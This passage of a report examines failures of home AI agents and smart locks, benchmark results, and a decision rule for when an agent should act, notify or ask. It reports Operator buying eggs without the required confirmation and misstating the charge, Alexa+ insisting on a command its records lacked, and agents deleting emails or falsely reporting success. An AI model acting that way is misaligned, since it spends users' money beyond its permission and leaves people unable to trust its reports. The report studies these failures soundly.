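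In the same month, an Amazon software engineer testing unreleased features of Alexa+, a language-model agent, at home asked it to turn off a light. It switched off the whole power strip, including an aquarium filter, and the fish died. Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'* reported the complaint, which was posted in an internal channel for testers. Other testers there described a device playing at full volume with nobody home and music starting at 3 a.m.

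In the aquarium case, the agent wrongly inferred the scope of a request. The case also shows how a requested action can keep an unrequested one from being noticed, because the light went out as the engineer wanted and gave no reason to look further. An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the messages concerned a version different from the public one, that internal testing is normal practice, and that the "overwhelming majority" of feedback from users had been positive. These statements may all be true, but they do not contradict the account of what happened to the fish.

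In January 2026 a user of the public version of Alexa+ posted a conversation with it about a light that had come on by itself. When the user asked why, Alexa+ replied that the user had requested it at 8:38 p.m. When the user asked for proof, Alexa+ found no such command in its records but kept insisting that the user had given it, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*. TechRadar's *'Maybe you're developing a case of selective hearing'* reports that many other users replied with similar stories. Neither article quotes Amazon.

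The evidence for this case is one person's post. A forgotten Routine, someone else in the house or a voice on television might have turned on the light. Whatever the cause, the assistant's explanation contradicted its own records, so the user could not rely on it to find out what had happened. A language-model agent can give a fluent reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it.

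### Locks

Most of the evidence that smart locks open when they shouldn't comes from owners' posts, which nobody has independently checked. Three posts on the forum of Wyze, a smart lock maker, show how such errors happen and how easily people could miss them.

In *Auto-unlock when were already home!*, a man writes that his lock had opened three times in two days "that I know of", although he and his wife had been home for hours each time. The lock's log listed the openings under his name as automatic unlocks. The lock also relocks itself after ten minutes, which limits the danger but means that anyone who tries the door later finds nothing wrong.

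*Mystery Palm Lock Automation Unlock With Geofence* (2026) describes a door that unlocked at 12:31 a.m. on 12 February while the family was indoors. They had a rule that unlocked it when a phone came within 500 feet. The owner suspected that the phone's estimated location had drifted away from the house and back, which the rule would treat as an arrival. Another user replied that all their own location rules had failed that night and blamed a cloud outage. Under either explanation, the rule worked as written but acted on false information.

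The third post, *Wyze Lock*, describes a door between a garage and a laundry room that unlocked at 1:45 p.m. for no reason the owner could find. He was at work more than eight miles away, and his wife, who was at home, wasn't using her phone. She noticed only because the couple had set some coloured bulbs to come on whenever that lock opened, an alert few households have.

Manufacturers know about the problem. Kwikset's *My Auto-Unlock by Distance (Geofencing) does not work as expected* explains that, "to prevent unintended unlocking", the phone must travel at least 250 feet from the house before its return can open the door. Wyze tells customers to stay outside the boundary for more than five minutes, because the lock treats a quicker return as a "false trigger". These checks should stop a phone at the edge of the boundary from repeatedly opening the door. They are weaker against bad location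 readings, because they rely on the same phone to report its location. If the phone wrongly reports that it is half a mile away for ten minutes, its "return" passes both checks.

### Purchases and messages

The best-known case of home devices buying something unasked may have involved few, if any, completed purchases. In January 2017, American media reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had ordered four pounds of cookies and a dollhouse costing about $170 through her family's Amazon Echo. When a presenter on a San Diego morning show repeated the girl's words, Echo devices in viewers' homes reportedly took them as a command and ordered dollhouses. According to Fortune (2017), the station said that "a handful" of people had complained. Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) reported only that the devices "tried to order" the dollhouses.

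Snopes' *Alexa orders dollhouse and cookies*, a fact-check published a month later, could not find any viewer who had received a dollhouse. Snopes tried the girl's request and several variations on two devices, and none produced an order. Amazon told Snopes that a voice purchase requires a request to order the product and then a spoken "yes". In a video of the family's Alexa record, Alexa appears to have answered the girl's question by saying it couldn't find an answer.

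The Snopes test doesn't rule out the original order, because Amazon could have changed the software in the weeks before the test and the girl may have said more than her mother found in the record. The wave of orders in San Diego is harder to believe. A television can wake a speaker, but somebody or something in each home would also have had to say "yes" at the right moment.

Eight years later, the same kind of safeguard failed, and this time the purchase went through. OpenAI's Operator was a language-model agent that could use websites through its own browser. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post wrote, in an account republished by the NZ Herald, that he asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery services so it could search them, which also let it use the credit cards saved there. He told it that it could add more eggs on one site to see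 the final price, then walked away from the computer.

A few minutes later his credit-card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had moved to Instacart and ordered eggs for $13.19, more than double the price it had found elsewhere. With delivery, fees and a tip, the total came to $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI said that Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase and had made a mistake. The company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies this wasn't the only time.

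Fowler found out within minutes because his card company, which had no part in the error, sent its own alert. If he had relied on Operator's report alone, he would have had the wrong price. As a journalist testing a new product, he also had reason to pay attention. A busy family might well assume that a $30 charge on their grocery account was for an order someone else in the household had placed.

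Several language-model cases from 2026 involve OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run themselves and connect to their accounts. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, set it up while snowed in at home in North Carolina and gave it access to his messages. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Spiers's *Revenge of the Angry Bot* retells a Wired writer's experience with an OpenClaw agent that tried to have several single servings of guacamole delivered to his house, apparently because it misjudged what he wanted. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes a malfunctioning agent that deleted emails until somebody intervened.

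None of these three cases involves a thermostat or a lock, but they matter for the home because the same kind of agent can have access to messages, shopping and devices at once. One wrong message to one contact would also have been much harder to notice than five hundred.

### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

A failure reaches the public only after several things have happened, and each of them filters out cases:

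public cases = failures × share noticed × share traced to the agent × share reported × share the press picks up

Invented numbers illustrate how few failures might lead to a post. Suppose people notice half of all failures, trace a fifth of those to the agent, and write a post about one in every hundred they trace. A thousand failures would then produce one post. If people instead wrote a post about one in every ten they trace, it would take only a hundred failures to produce one. Nobody has measured these shares for home agents, so the number of posts can't be used to estimate the number of failures.

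Failures that strike many homes together are also more likely to pass the filter. A bad update, a utility's command and a cloud outage each left many people with the same complaint on the same day, which helped them work out the cause and gave journalists a story. A lock that misjudges a phone's location fails in one home at a time, and its owner may blame a spouse or never find out. The large incidents on record all involve simpler automation, and most of the language-model cases involve one household, but we can't tell from this pattern which kind of agent fails more often.

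Press interest distorts the picture further. The AI Incident Database lists 35 reports under its entry on Alexa responding to sounds around it, which includes the dollhouses, and three for the Eight Sleep beds. Its *Incident 1028* lists one report for the egg purchase, which OpenAI admitted. The Alexa case drew the most coverage because the dollhouse story was more entertaining than a grocery bill, but it has the weakest evidence of the three.

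The databases can't correct this because they depend on what others have published, so they would miss a failure that nobody noticed. The AI Incident Database lists an incident only if it has already been published elsewhere, unless it is a variant of a known case. The OECD's monitor labels news articles and sets aside those that describe no actual harm or specific hazard.

Even a complete list of failures would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because no company has published the total number of actions taken by the devices in these cases. Amazon has given the share of Alexa's smart-home activity that starts without a spoken request, but not the total amount of activity. Amazon's testers' channel had more than 6,400 members, and dozens of them complained about routine tasks breaking down. These are counts of people rather than actions, and one person's Alexa may carry out hundreds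 of actions in a month.

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer pogueman gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and found that it got about half of them right. This is one of the few published counts with a known total. But the reviewer asked for every task and watched what happened, so the figure can't be applied to actions that an agent takes unasked while nobody is looking.

Companies could supply much of the missing data. Xcel knew how many thermostats it had locked, and Nest could presumably see how many of its thermostats had gone offline. If a lock records each automatic opening, its maker could compare those records with which phones were already in the house. Of the companies in these cases, only Xcel said how many homes were affected.

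## How often do language-model agents make mistakes in a home?

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from public incidents, but they can from tests in simulated homes, where they know how many tasks they set and what the right result was. Even the best agent in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, failed about one task in seven. But benchmark tasks are harder than most of what a home agent does in a day, so the results show which kinds of task go wrong better than they show how often a real household would have trouble.

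### Inside a simulated home

A simulated home is a program that stores rooms, devices and each device's state, such as "off" or "32% brightness". Researchers choose the starting states and give the agent a request. The agent sends commands, the program updates the devices, and a checker compares the final states with the correct ones. If the agent should reply with an answer or a question instead, a second language model usually judges the reply.

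In one item from *SMH-Bench*, a user asks the agent to turn on every kitchen light that is off and set it to 70% brightness. The agent has a list of rooms and devices but not the devices' states. It searches the kitchen and finds four lights, one of which is part of a fan. It looks up each light's state and the commands it accepts. All four are off, with brightness settings between 16% and 33%. The agent sends eight commands, two for each light. The commands to the fan must specify its light, because a plain "turn on" wouldn't switch on the light. The agent then tells the user that the job is done.

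The checker compares the home before and after the task and ignores that last message. The agent passes only if all four lights are on at 70% and no other device has changed, so it fails if it leaves even one light at 16%. Each task also has a one-shot version, in which the model receives the full state of the home at the start and must give all its commands in a single reply.

### Four benchmarks

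*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home that changes over time. An air conditioner cools its room gradually, a washing machine takes a while to finish, and the researchers can speed up the clock to see at once whether a scheduled command worked. Half of the 600 tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and explain why.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes impossible requests, such as one for a device the room doesn't have. It has 100 homes and more than 170,000 requests, with 17,366 of the requests set aside for testing.

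Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SmartBench*, tested monitoring instead of control. The model reads a snapshot of a home or a sequence of events and says whether something is wrong, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at once. It takes no action. Half of the 4,400 samples contain a fault. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real faults it finds):

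F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Benchmark | Test items | Models | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SMH-Bench* | 1,100 | 13 | 45.9% (Qwen3.5-4B, one-shot) | 85.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, interactive) |
| SimuHome | 600 | 18 | 0% (Llama 3.2 1B) | 77% (GPT-5.1) |
| SmartBench, snapshots | 2,000 | 10 | F1 of 46.2% (Qwen3-8B) | F1 of 79.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| SmartBench, sequences | 2,400 | 10 | F1 of 52.6% (DeepSeek-V3) | F1 of 67.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
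| HomeBench | 17,366 | 13 | 0.9% (Mistral 7B) | 74.4% (o3-mini, with examples) |

The rows use different tasks and scoring, so comparing figures across rows doesn't show which agent is better. The SimuHome figures are averages over twelve categories of equal size. Zou and colleagues tested 13 models, and the table covers the ten in their main comparison.

Most of the models tested in HomeBench date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The newest models in the table's benchmarks, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were already available when *SMH-Bench* appeared in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since, and today's best agents probably do better.

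Accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. As an interactive agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% of simple commands right but only 64% of tasks that required an automation rule. No model in *SMH-Bench* scored above 71% on automations in either version. A faulty automation rule matters more than a misunderstood command because the rule keeps running.

Agents also failed more often in larger homes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 90.2% in small flats to 78.6% in a home with 31 rooms and 135 devices. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 85.6% to 57.7%, and from 80.8% to 14% on requests that combine several devices or conditions.

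### Newer models on HomeBench's hardest requests

Li and colleagues' best model, o3-mini, did worst on requests that contain several commands, only some of which the home can carry out. Even with four worked examples in its prompt, it got only 38.49% of them entirely right. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave 250 of these requests to six models, three of them newer than any in the original HomeBench tests. They reported the highest F1 score, 89.9%, for one of xAI's Grok 4 models.

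This comparison exaggerates the improvement because a partly correct response earns credit under F1 but not under the success rate. On the same kind of request, o3-mini's F1 was 85.57%, only about four points lower.

A rough calculation shows how a high F1 can go with a low success rate. These requests involve 6.2 operations on average. An agent that got each operation right 85.57% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in 0.8557^6.2 ≈ 38% of requests, which is close to o3-mini's actual result. The same calculation for 89.9% gives about 52%, so if the pattern holds, the best of the newer models would still get something wrong in nearly half of these requests.

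Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also let the models work in a loop, in which they act, observe the result and choose the next step. This lowered the scores of five of the six models, though mostly by less than the margin of error. In *SMH-Bench*, by contrast, the interactive version helped 11 of 13 models, especially with vague requests, where the agent can look up what it needs to know. The difference may be because the HomeBench prompt already lists the devices, so the agent has little to look up.

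The same researchers then wrote a small test of how well agents recover from failures, such as a power cut, a cloud outage or sensors that disagree. On the 25 scored cases, F1 ranged from about 33% to 49% across all models and methods. The researchers recommend loops for this kind of work, but the margins of error, at 5 to 10 points, are too wide to show that loops help. The low scores are a stronger finding, and they matter because an agent that runs unattended will meet failures like these with nobody there to help.

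### Spotting that something is wrong

An unattended agent also has to notice trouble without being asked. On SmartBench's sequences of events, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 67.6%, and it raised false alarms on 78.2% of the normal sequences. Its score is barely better than the 66.7% a program would get by raising an alarm every time. Because half of the samples contain a fault, such a program would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

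GPT-5 was more restrained. It raised false alarms on 22.2% of normal sequences but found only 48.8% of the faulty ones. In a real home, where faults are much rarer than in the benchmark, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one sequence in a hundred contains a fault. The share of alarms that are genuine would then be:

(0.01 × 0.488) / (0.01 × 0.488 + 0.99 × 0.222) ≈ 0.02

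About one alarm in 46 would be real, and a household would soon stop reading them.

The models were also poor at identifying which devices were responsible. Zou and colleagues scored the overlap between the devices a model identified and the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match, and the best average on sequences was 0.365. Worked examples in the prompt helped in a smaller trial, but the average F1 on sequences was still only 71.2%.

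Each sequence comes with a short description of the household, which may mention a night-shift worker. The thermostat in the cold-bedroom example had no such information. Even with these descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 did worst on faults that involved who was at home, and Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on them too.

### Which mistakes would a resident see?

The mistakes below run roughly from easiest to hardest for a resident to notice. SmartBench measures none of them, because the models it tests don't control anything.

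| Mistake | *SMH-Bench* | SimuHome | HomeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing clarifying question | Yes | Partly | No |
| Wrong time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impossible request carried out | Not as a category | Yes | Yes |
| False report of success | No | Partly | No |

Agents sometimes operate the wrong device. Someone waiting for the bedroom light will notice if it stays off, but is less likely to notice that the agent has also switched something off in another room, as happened with the aquarium filter. *SMH-Bench* detects such side effects by checking that nothing else has changed. In Seo and colleagues' feasible scheduling tasks, control errors (a wrong device, a wrong command or a skipped step) caused 34 of GPT-4.1's 85 failures.

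Some of the failures in these tests wouldn't bother anyone. When users hinted at what they wanted instead of giving a command, GPT-4.1 succeeded only 44% of the time, partly because it faded lights up over two or three seconds and the test checked them immediately. Delaying the check by three seconds raised the score to 62%.

Agents sometimes guess what a vague request means when they should ask. A wrong guess is easy to see if the person who made the request is in the room. In the one-shot version of *SMH-Bench*, four models examined in detail each acted 25 to 46 times when they should have asked, and asked 14 to 85 times about a request that was already clear. Being able to inspect the home raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on vague requests from 61.3% to 91.3%.

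GPT-4.1 failed 28 of the 50 tasks in which users hinted at what they wanted. In a side experiment, Seo and colleagues then gave it a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to ask when unsure. It used the tool in only ten of those 28 tasks.

An agent can also schedule an action for the **wrong time**, and the effect comes later, perhaps when everyone is out. Miscalculated times caused 21 of the same 85 scheduling failures. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better than GPT-4.1 but still got only 56% to 72% of the scheduling tasks that were possible right, depending on the type. It often took around two minutes per task, which is too slow for someone standing in the dark waiting for a light but would matter less for an action nobody is waiting for.

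The agent may not detect the failure either. When it schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that the command was scheduled. If the command later fails, the agent receives no error. Seo and colleagues say that real platforms work similarly.

They then prompted GPT-4.1 to review its schedule every five minutes and to check the home afterwards. It recovered from 7 of the 85 failures. When a simulated user told it that the device was in the wrong state, it recovered from 52. The agent rarely found its own mistakes, though it could often repair them once told. In a real home, a person would have to notice the mistake before they could point it out.

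GPT-4.1 went ahead with 95 of 150 impossible scheduling requests as if nothing were wrong. Suppose a user asks for the dehumidifier to start at 5:50, ten minutes before the washing machine finishes, but the machine will actually finish at 6:30. An agent that obeys will start the dehumidifier half an hour too early, and the user will see exactly what they asked for.

GPT-5.1 correctly handled 92% to 100% of requests whose contradiction concerned a single point in time, but only 44% of those that asked several devices to finish by a deadline at least one couldn't meet. On HomeBench, GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly handled none of the requests made up entirely of impossible commands when it was given no examples, and 61.86% when it was given some.

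**A false report of success** is the hardest mistake to notice, because a resident who is told that a task succeeded has a reason not to check. None of the benchmarks counts these reports separately. In some of Seo and colleagues' impossible tasks, the judge fails an agent that claims success, but it also fails agents for other reasons, and the score doesn't separate them. In *SMH-Bench*, the checker ignores the agent's closing message when the task is to change a device's state.

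One failure in *SMH-Bench* shows how a false report could arise. Asked to start a water heater, the agent chose the right heater and command but left out two of the three required settings. The simulator rejected the command, so the heater never started. The agent would have received the same score whether it admitted the failure or told the user that the water was heating.

### Harmful requests at the start of a session

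Most of these tests begin a new session for every task. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that starting a new session affects how readily an agent complies with a harmful request. They wrote 400 such requests for 16 simulated settings, including a smart home with cameras, door locks and carbon monoxide detectors. The smart-home requests include disabling the detectors, pressuring a tenant for rent, and harassing a former partner through access the user has kept.

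Seven open models received each request either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. With all 16 settings combined, the safety rate, the share of cases in which the agent avoided the harmful action, was 9 to 52 percentage points higher after 20 tasks than at the start. It rose from 5.7% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% for Gemma 4 26B, the safest model.

Sun and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the ordinary requests in the conversation and less to the agent's own replies. They recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it takes requests from users. The earlier tasks made little difference to accuracy on tests of ordinary tool use, so this approach shouldn't be expected to prevent everyday mistakes. But a home agent that starts a new session each time a sensor triggers it would always be in the condition where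 these models were least safe.

### From benchmark scores to a real home

These benchmarks leave out much of what makes home agents hard to oversee. In the three that test control, each task starts with a user's request, even if the agent then writes a rule that will run later. None of the benchmarks scores an agent for deciding on its own that the house is empty and the heating should be turned down. SmartBench comes closest, but the models it tests only report what they find.

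Success in the three control benchmarks also means doing what one user wants. If the account holder asks for a colder house, an agent that obeys passes, even if someone asleep upstairs would have wanted it warmer. *SMH-Bench* includes stored preferences and multi-turn conversations, but not months of unattended running in which preferences go out of date, sensors fail and old rules pile up.

Small error rates add up over such a period. As an illustration, take an agent that carries out 40 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong:

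40 × 0.01 = 0.4 errors a day, or one every two and a half days

An agent that takes 40 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong would make about 146 errors a year. But if the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so a resident who watched closely for a day would probably see nothing wrong. Real errors would be less evenly spread, since a faulty rule causes the same mistake each time it runs.

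Many of a home's 40 actions a day would be easy and repetitive, so an agent would probably make fewer than the six daily errors implied by the best agent's failure rate of about 15% in *SMH-Bench*. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate on such everyday tasks is below 1%, a benchmark would need about 300 independent tasks, even if the agent failed none of them. SimuHome has 50 in each category, so GPT-5.1's perfect score on questions about the state of the home is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%.

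## When should an agent act silently, tell someone or ask first?

An agent that makes mistakes can still be worth having if it asks at the right moments. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, uses decision theory to identify those moments. Mutlu's design course at the University of Wisconsin presents the paper as "the foundational framework" for software that acts unprompted.

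Horvitz's test system, LookOut, examined the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in between, LookOut asked, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. A wrong guess put an unwanted window on the user's screen. A wrong guess about a front door can do much more harm, but the same reasoning applies to both.

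### The decision rule

The rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that the household wants the action, B the benefit if they do, C the harm if they don't, and q the cost of a question that settles the matter. Doing nothing counts as zero, so the expected value of acting is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is 99 times the good, the agent should act only when it is more than 99% sure it is right.

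An agent that asks will act only if the answer is yes, so it gets the benefit with probability p and never does the harm. It pays for the question either way:

pB − q

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above q/B. It beats acting when the expected harm of acting, (1 − p)C, is greater than q, which means that p is below 1 − q/C. Asking is therefore the best choice when:

q/B < p < 1 − q/C

If q is greater than BC/(B + C), no value of p satisfies this condition, so asking is never worthwhile and the agent should use the simpler threshold for acting.

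Horvitz states the rule more generally. He values each outcome separately, so a question can be more annoying when the person didn't want the action than when they did. The version here assumes the question is equally annoying in both cases.

### Heating and unlocking

Suppose a thermostat can turn the heat down when nobody is home, with B = 1, C = 1 and q = 0.3. The burden of a question is then 30% of what the action could gain. The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.3, ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and act when p is above 0.7.

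In the cold-bedroom example, the software estimated a 92% chance that the house was empty. Acting had an expected value of 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 and asking had 0.92 − 0.3 = 0.62, so an agent that followed the rule perfectly would still have let the night worker's bedroom go cold. The household benefits on most such mornings, but the harm on the rest falls on one person.

Whether that is acceptable depends on C. With p at 0.92, asking is better once C is above 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75. The account holder, who is at work, might well say that a cold bedroom is about as bad as a wasted morning of heating. The person in the bedroom might say it is five times as bad, in which case the agent should have asked.

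Now take a lock that can open the front door when a resident seems to be arriving. Getting in without looking for keys is pleasant, so let B = 2. Opening the door to a stranger could be a disaster, so let C = 200. With q still at 0.3, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.15 and 0.9985.

At 99% confidence, unlocking without asking has an expected value of 1.98 − 2 = −0.02, slightly worse than leaving the door shut, while asking first has an expected value of 1.68. The agent should open the door silently only if it expects to be wrong less than about once in 667 times. The Wyze locks that opened while their owners were already indoors relied on a phone's estimated location, and nothing in the owners' accounts suggests that the estimate was this reliable.

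A question is also more disruptive at some times of the day than at others. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help matters more when they are in a hurry. LookOut learned how long people spent reading a message before they turned to their calendar, and waited about that long before offering help.

Asking is more of a burden when it wakes somebody. If this raises the burden of a question about the heating from 0.3 to 0.6, it exceeds the limit of 0.5 for this example, so the agent should act without asking if p is above 0.5 and otherwise do nothing. For the lock, the limit is almost 2, so a question at midnight can still be worthwhile.

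### Acting first and telling someone afterwards

When LookOut acted, the calendar opened in front of the user, so they knew about it at once. A home agent can act without anybody knowing, which makes telling someone afterwards a separate choice. Let n be the cost of a message and r the share of the harm that it allows people to undo. The expected value of acting and then telling is:

pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)C − n

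Telling beats silence when the harm it is expected to undo is greater than the cost of the message:

(1 − p) × r × C > n

Suppose that a message costs 0.05, since it needs no reply. For heating, let r = 0.8, because somebody who learns of the mistake soon can turn the heat back up before the house gets very cold. For unlocking, let r = 0.1, because an intruder may be inside before anyone reads the message. The expected values are then:

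| | Heating, p = 0.92 | Unlocking, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act silently | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| Act, then tell | 0.854 | 0.13 |
| Ask first | 0.62 | 1.68 |

Telling is narrowly the best choice for heating. With these numbers, it beats asking at every value of p, because a message causes little trouble and lets someone undo most of the harm. The agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.21, act and tell someone when p is between 0.21 and 0.94, and act silently when p is above that.

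For unlocking, acting and telling the user is better than acting silently at p = 0.99, but far worse than asking first. It is never the best choice at any value of p. It is better than asking only when p is above about 0.9986, and a mistake is then so unlikely that the message isn't worth sending.

These results depend heavily on r. If somebody reads every message within seconds and can relock the door from the phone, r for unlocking might be 0.9, and telling would become the best choice starting at about 98.75% confidence. But one of the Wyze doors opened at 12:31 a.m., when few people are watching their phones. The heating result is equally sensitive to r. If the message goes to an account holder who also thinks the house is empty, nobody corrects the mistake and r is zero.

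### How many messages are too many?

An agent that acts 40 times a day and announces every action sends people 40 messages a day. If 1% of its actions are wrong, about one message in 100 describes an error.

Under the decision rule, announcing a type of action is worthwhile only if there are fewer than rC/n notices per error. For heating, the limit is 0.8 × 1 / 0.05 = 16, so 100 notices per error is far too many. For unlocking, it is 0.1 × 200 / 0.05 = 400. A household that lets the agent open a lock without asking should want to be told every time, though asking first would be better.

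This calculation treats each message separately, so it understates the drawbacks of frequent messages. People who get many useless alerts tend to stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue, so r falls as the number of messages rises. If a household reads only one heating message in five, r drops from 0.8 to 0.16 and the limit drops from 16 notices per error to about three. People can also miss a message about the door among many about lamps.

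Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a filter can reduce interruptions. In *ProAgent*, they describe an assistant for augmented-reality glasses, which display information in the wearer's view. The assistant uses cameras and other sensors to work out what the wearer is doing and offers help unprompted, such as the next train's arrival time. When the researchers switched off a component meant to prevent unnecessary interruptions, the number of reminders nearly doubled. Offers of help that nobody needed (false detections) rose by 5.3%. Overall accuracy (F1) hardly changed, so the extra reminders interrupted the wearer with almost no benefit.

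Participants in the same study noticed the difference. Several found rival systems more intrusive because they offered help too often or at irrelevant moments, for example by commenting on subway advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. But the participants were rating examples of help, so the results can't show how many messages they would still read after six months. Nest thermostats kept records that never interrupted anyone, and the owners whom Yang, Newman and Forlizzi revisited had mostly stopped checking them within a year or two.

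Google's *Gemini for Home* says that people who had been out all day used to scroll through a long timeline of video clips or "hundreds of notifications" to work out what had happened at home, though Google has a commercial reason to describe notifications as a burden. A single unusual alert can work much better. The alerts about the June oven and Fowler's eggs each reported something the recipient didn't expect, and neither was one of dozens of similar alerts from the same device.

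### What people want from an assistant that acts first

Three recent studies asked people how an assistant should behave when nobody has given it an instruction. All are small, and none left an agent running in participants' homes, so they are better evidence about preferences than about what people would do.

ProAgent's user study had 20 participants with an average age of 24, and 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant. More than 85% agreed that the timing of its help was appropriate, and 75% found the content useful. Three quarters said it was not intrusive, and the rest were neutral. Overall, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life. These are good scores, but ProAgent only offers information, so participants did not experience the effects of a mistaken action, such as coming home to a cold house.

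In their comments, the participants said they disliked systems that asked whether they needed help and preferred ones that gave them an arrival time or a price. A home agent that asks "Would you like help with the heating?" leaves the person to work out what to do. "Nobody seems to be home. Lower the heat to 15°C?" needs only a yes or no, so q, the burden of asking, should be lower.

A question is also useful only for a limited time. Yang and colleagues report that the periods participants marked as acceptable for help averaged only 2.8 minutes. Decisions about heating can wait longer than decisions about trains, but a resident standing at a locked door in the rain can't wait long. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. LookOut in effect treated silence as a no. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the person was to want its help, then apologised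 and disappeared.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on the reactions of 1,000 simulated people, played by language models and given different habits and preferences. They then tested it with 34 real people, who read short illustrated stories about daily situations and chose the more appropriate of two possible assistant responses to each. The participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

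The modest margin is unsurprising because the responses were personalised for simulated characters, not for the participants. The explanations are more useful because they show that people rejected suggestions that came "too early" or "too late", even when the content was reasonable, and preferred assistants that asked before acting. People tended to care about the same things but wanted different amounts of them, so a single setting for every household would suit many people badly.

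In a second experiment, the same participants rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Because each group had only about 11 people, the researchers describe this result without claiming it proves an effect. Some participants with the assistant that didn't adapt noticed that their ratings seemed to make no difference, which suggests that an agent should visibly respond when people correct it.

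Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about a robotic furniture system with a cabinet that has motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the house. After watching videos of the system, participants frequently wanted it to ask for confirmation before closing a drawer or moving. One wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers to avoid being startled.

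But all four were happy for the cart to come to them automatically when both their hands were full. This fits the decision rule well. A person carrying heavy shopping gains more from the help and has more trouble answering a question, so both B and q go up. One participant also wanted the cart to serve as a chair, but only on request. Four people are too few to show what older adults in general want, but these four wanted different rules for different actions by the same machine.

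The participants in the last two studies wanted more questions from the agent than the young ProAgent users did, probably because more was at stake. An unwanted bus timetable distracts someone for a moment, while a moving cart can knock somebody over. People already seem to apply something like the decision rule.

### Choosing a format

The format of a message largely decides who gets it and how soon, and so how much of the harm anyone can undo:

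| Format | Who gets it | What it can prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate phone alert | People with the app | Most of the harm, if they look at once and know what is happening at home | Interrupts people who may be unable to judge |
| Daily digest | Whoever reads it | Repeats of the mistake | Comes too late for the first one |
| Light or sound on the device | Anyone nearby | Most of the harm, if somebody is there and understands it | Can't explain much |
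| Spoken notice | Anyone within earshot | Most of the harm, if somebody objects | Wakes sleepers, and visitors can hear it |

A digest is useful even though it arrives after the fact, because many of an agent's mistakes repeat. Suppose a faulty rule opens the blinds at 5 a.m. every day. If somebody reads the digest on the first evening and deletes the rule, they prevent 29 of the month's 30 early awakenings. But with a wrong purchase or an open door, the first time may be the only one that matters.

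Lights and sounds come closest to Weiser and Brown's calm technology. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), Xuan, Wu and colleagues reviewed studies of assistants and concluded that when an assistant interrupts what people are doing, they generally prefer subtle cues, such as soft chimes, or cues that ask permission. People can tell from a chime that something has happened, but not what or why.

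Spoken notices can give a reason, and they reach residents who have no access to the account. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, two of the four participants wanted the furniture to speak when they were looking for something, and another wanted a spoken warning of where the cart was about to go. One wanted voice and light cues together as a reminder of what to take when leaving the house. Using both signals also helps people who can't hear or see well.

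Each format fails the night worker in a different way. A phone alert goes to the account holder, who also thinks the house is empty. A spoken notice wakes the worker. The worker may learn from a digest that evening why the bedroom was cold, but only if they receive it. The best choice may be a line on the thermostat's display, such as "Lowered to 15°C at 9:20 because nobody seemed to be home". It wouldn't save that morning's sleep, but at noon the worker would see why the room had been cold and could stop it from happening again.

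### Summaries written by AI

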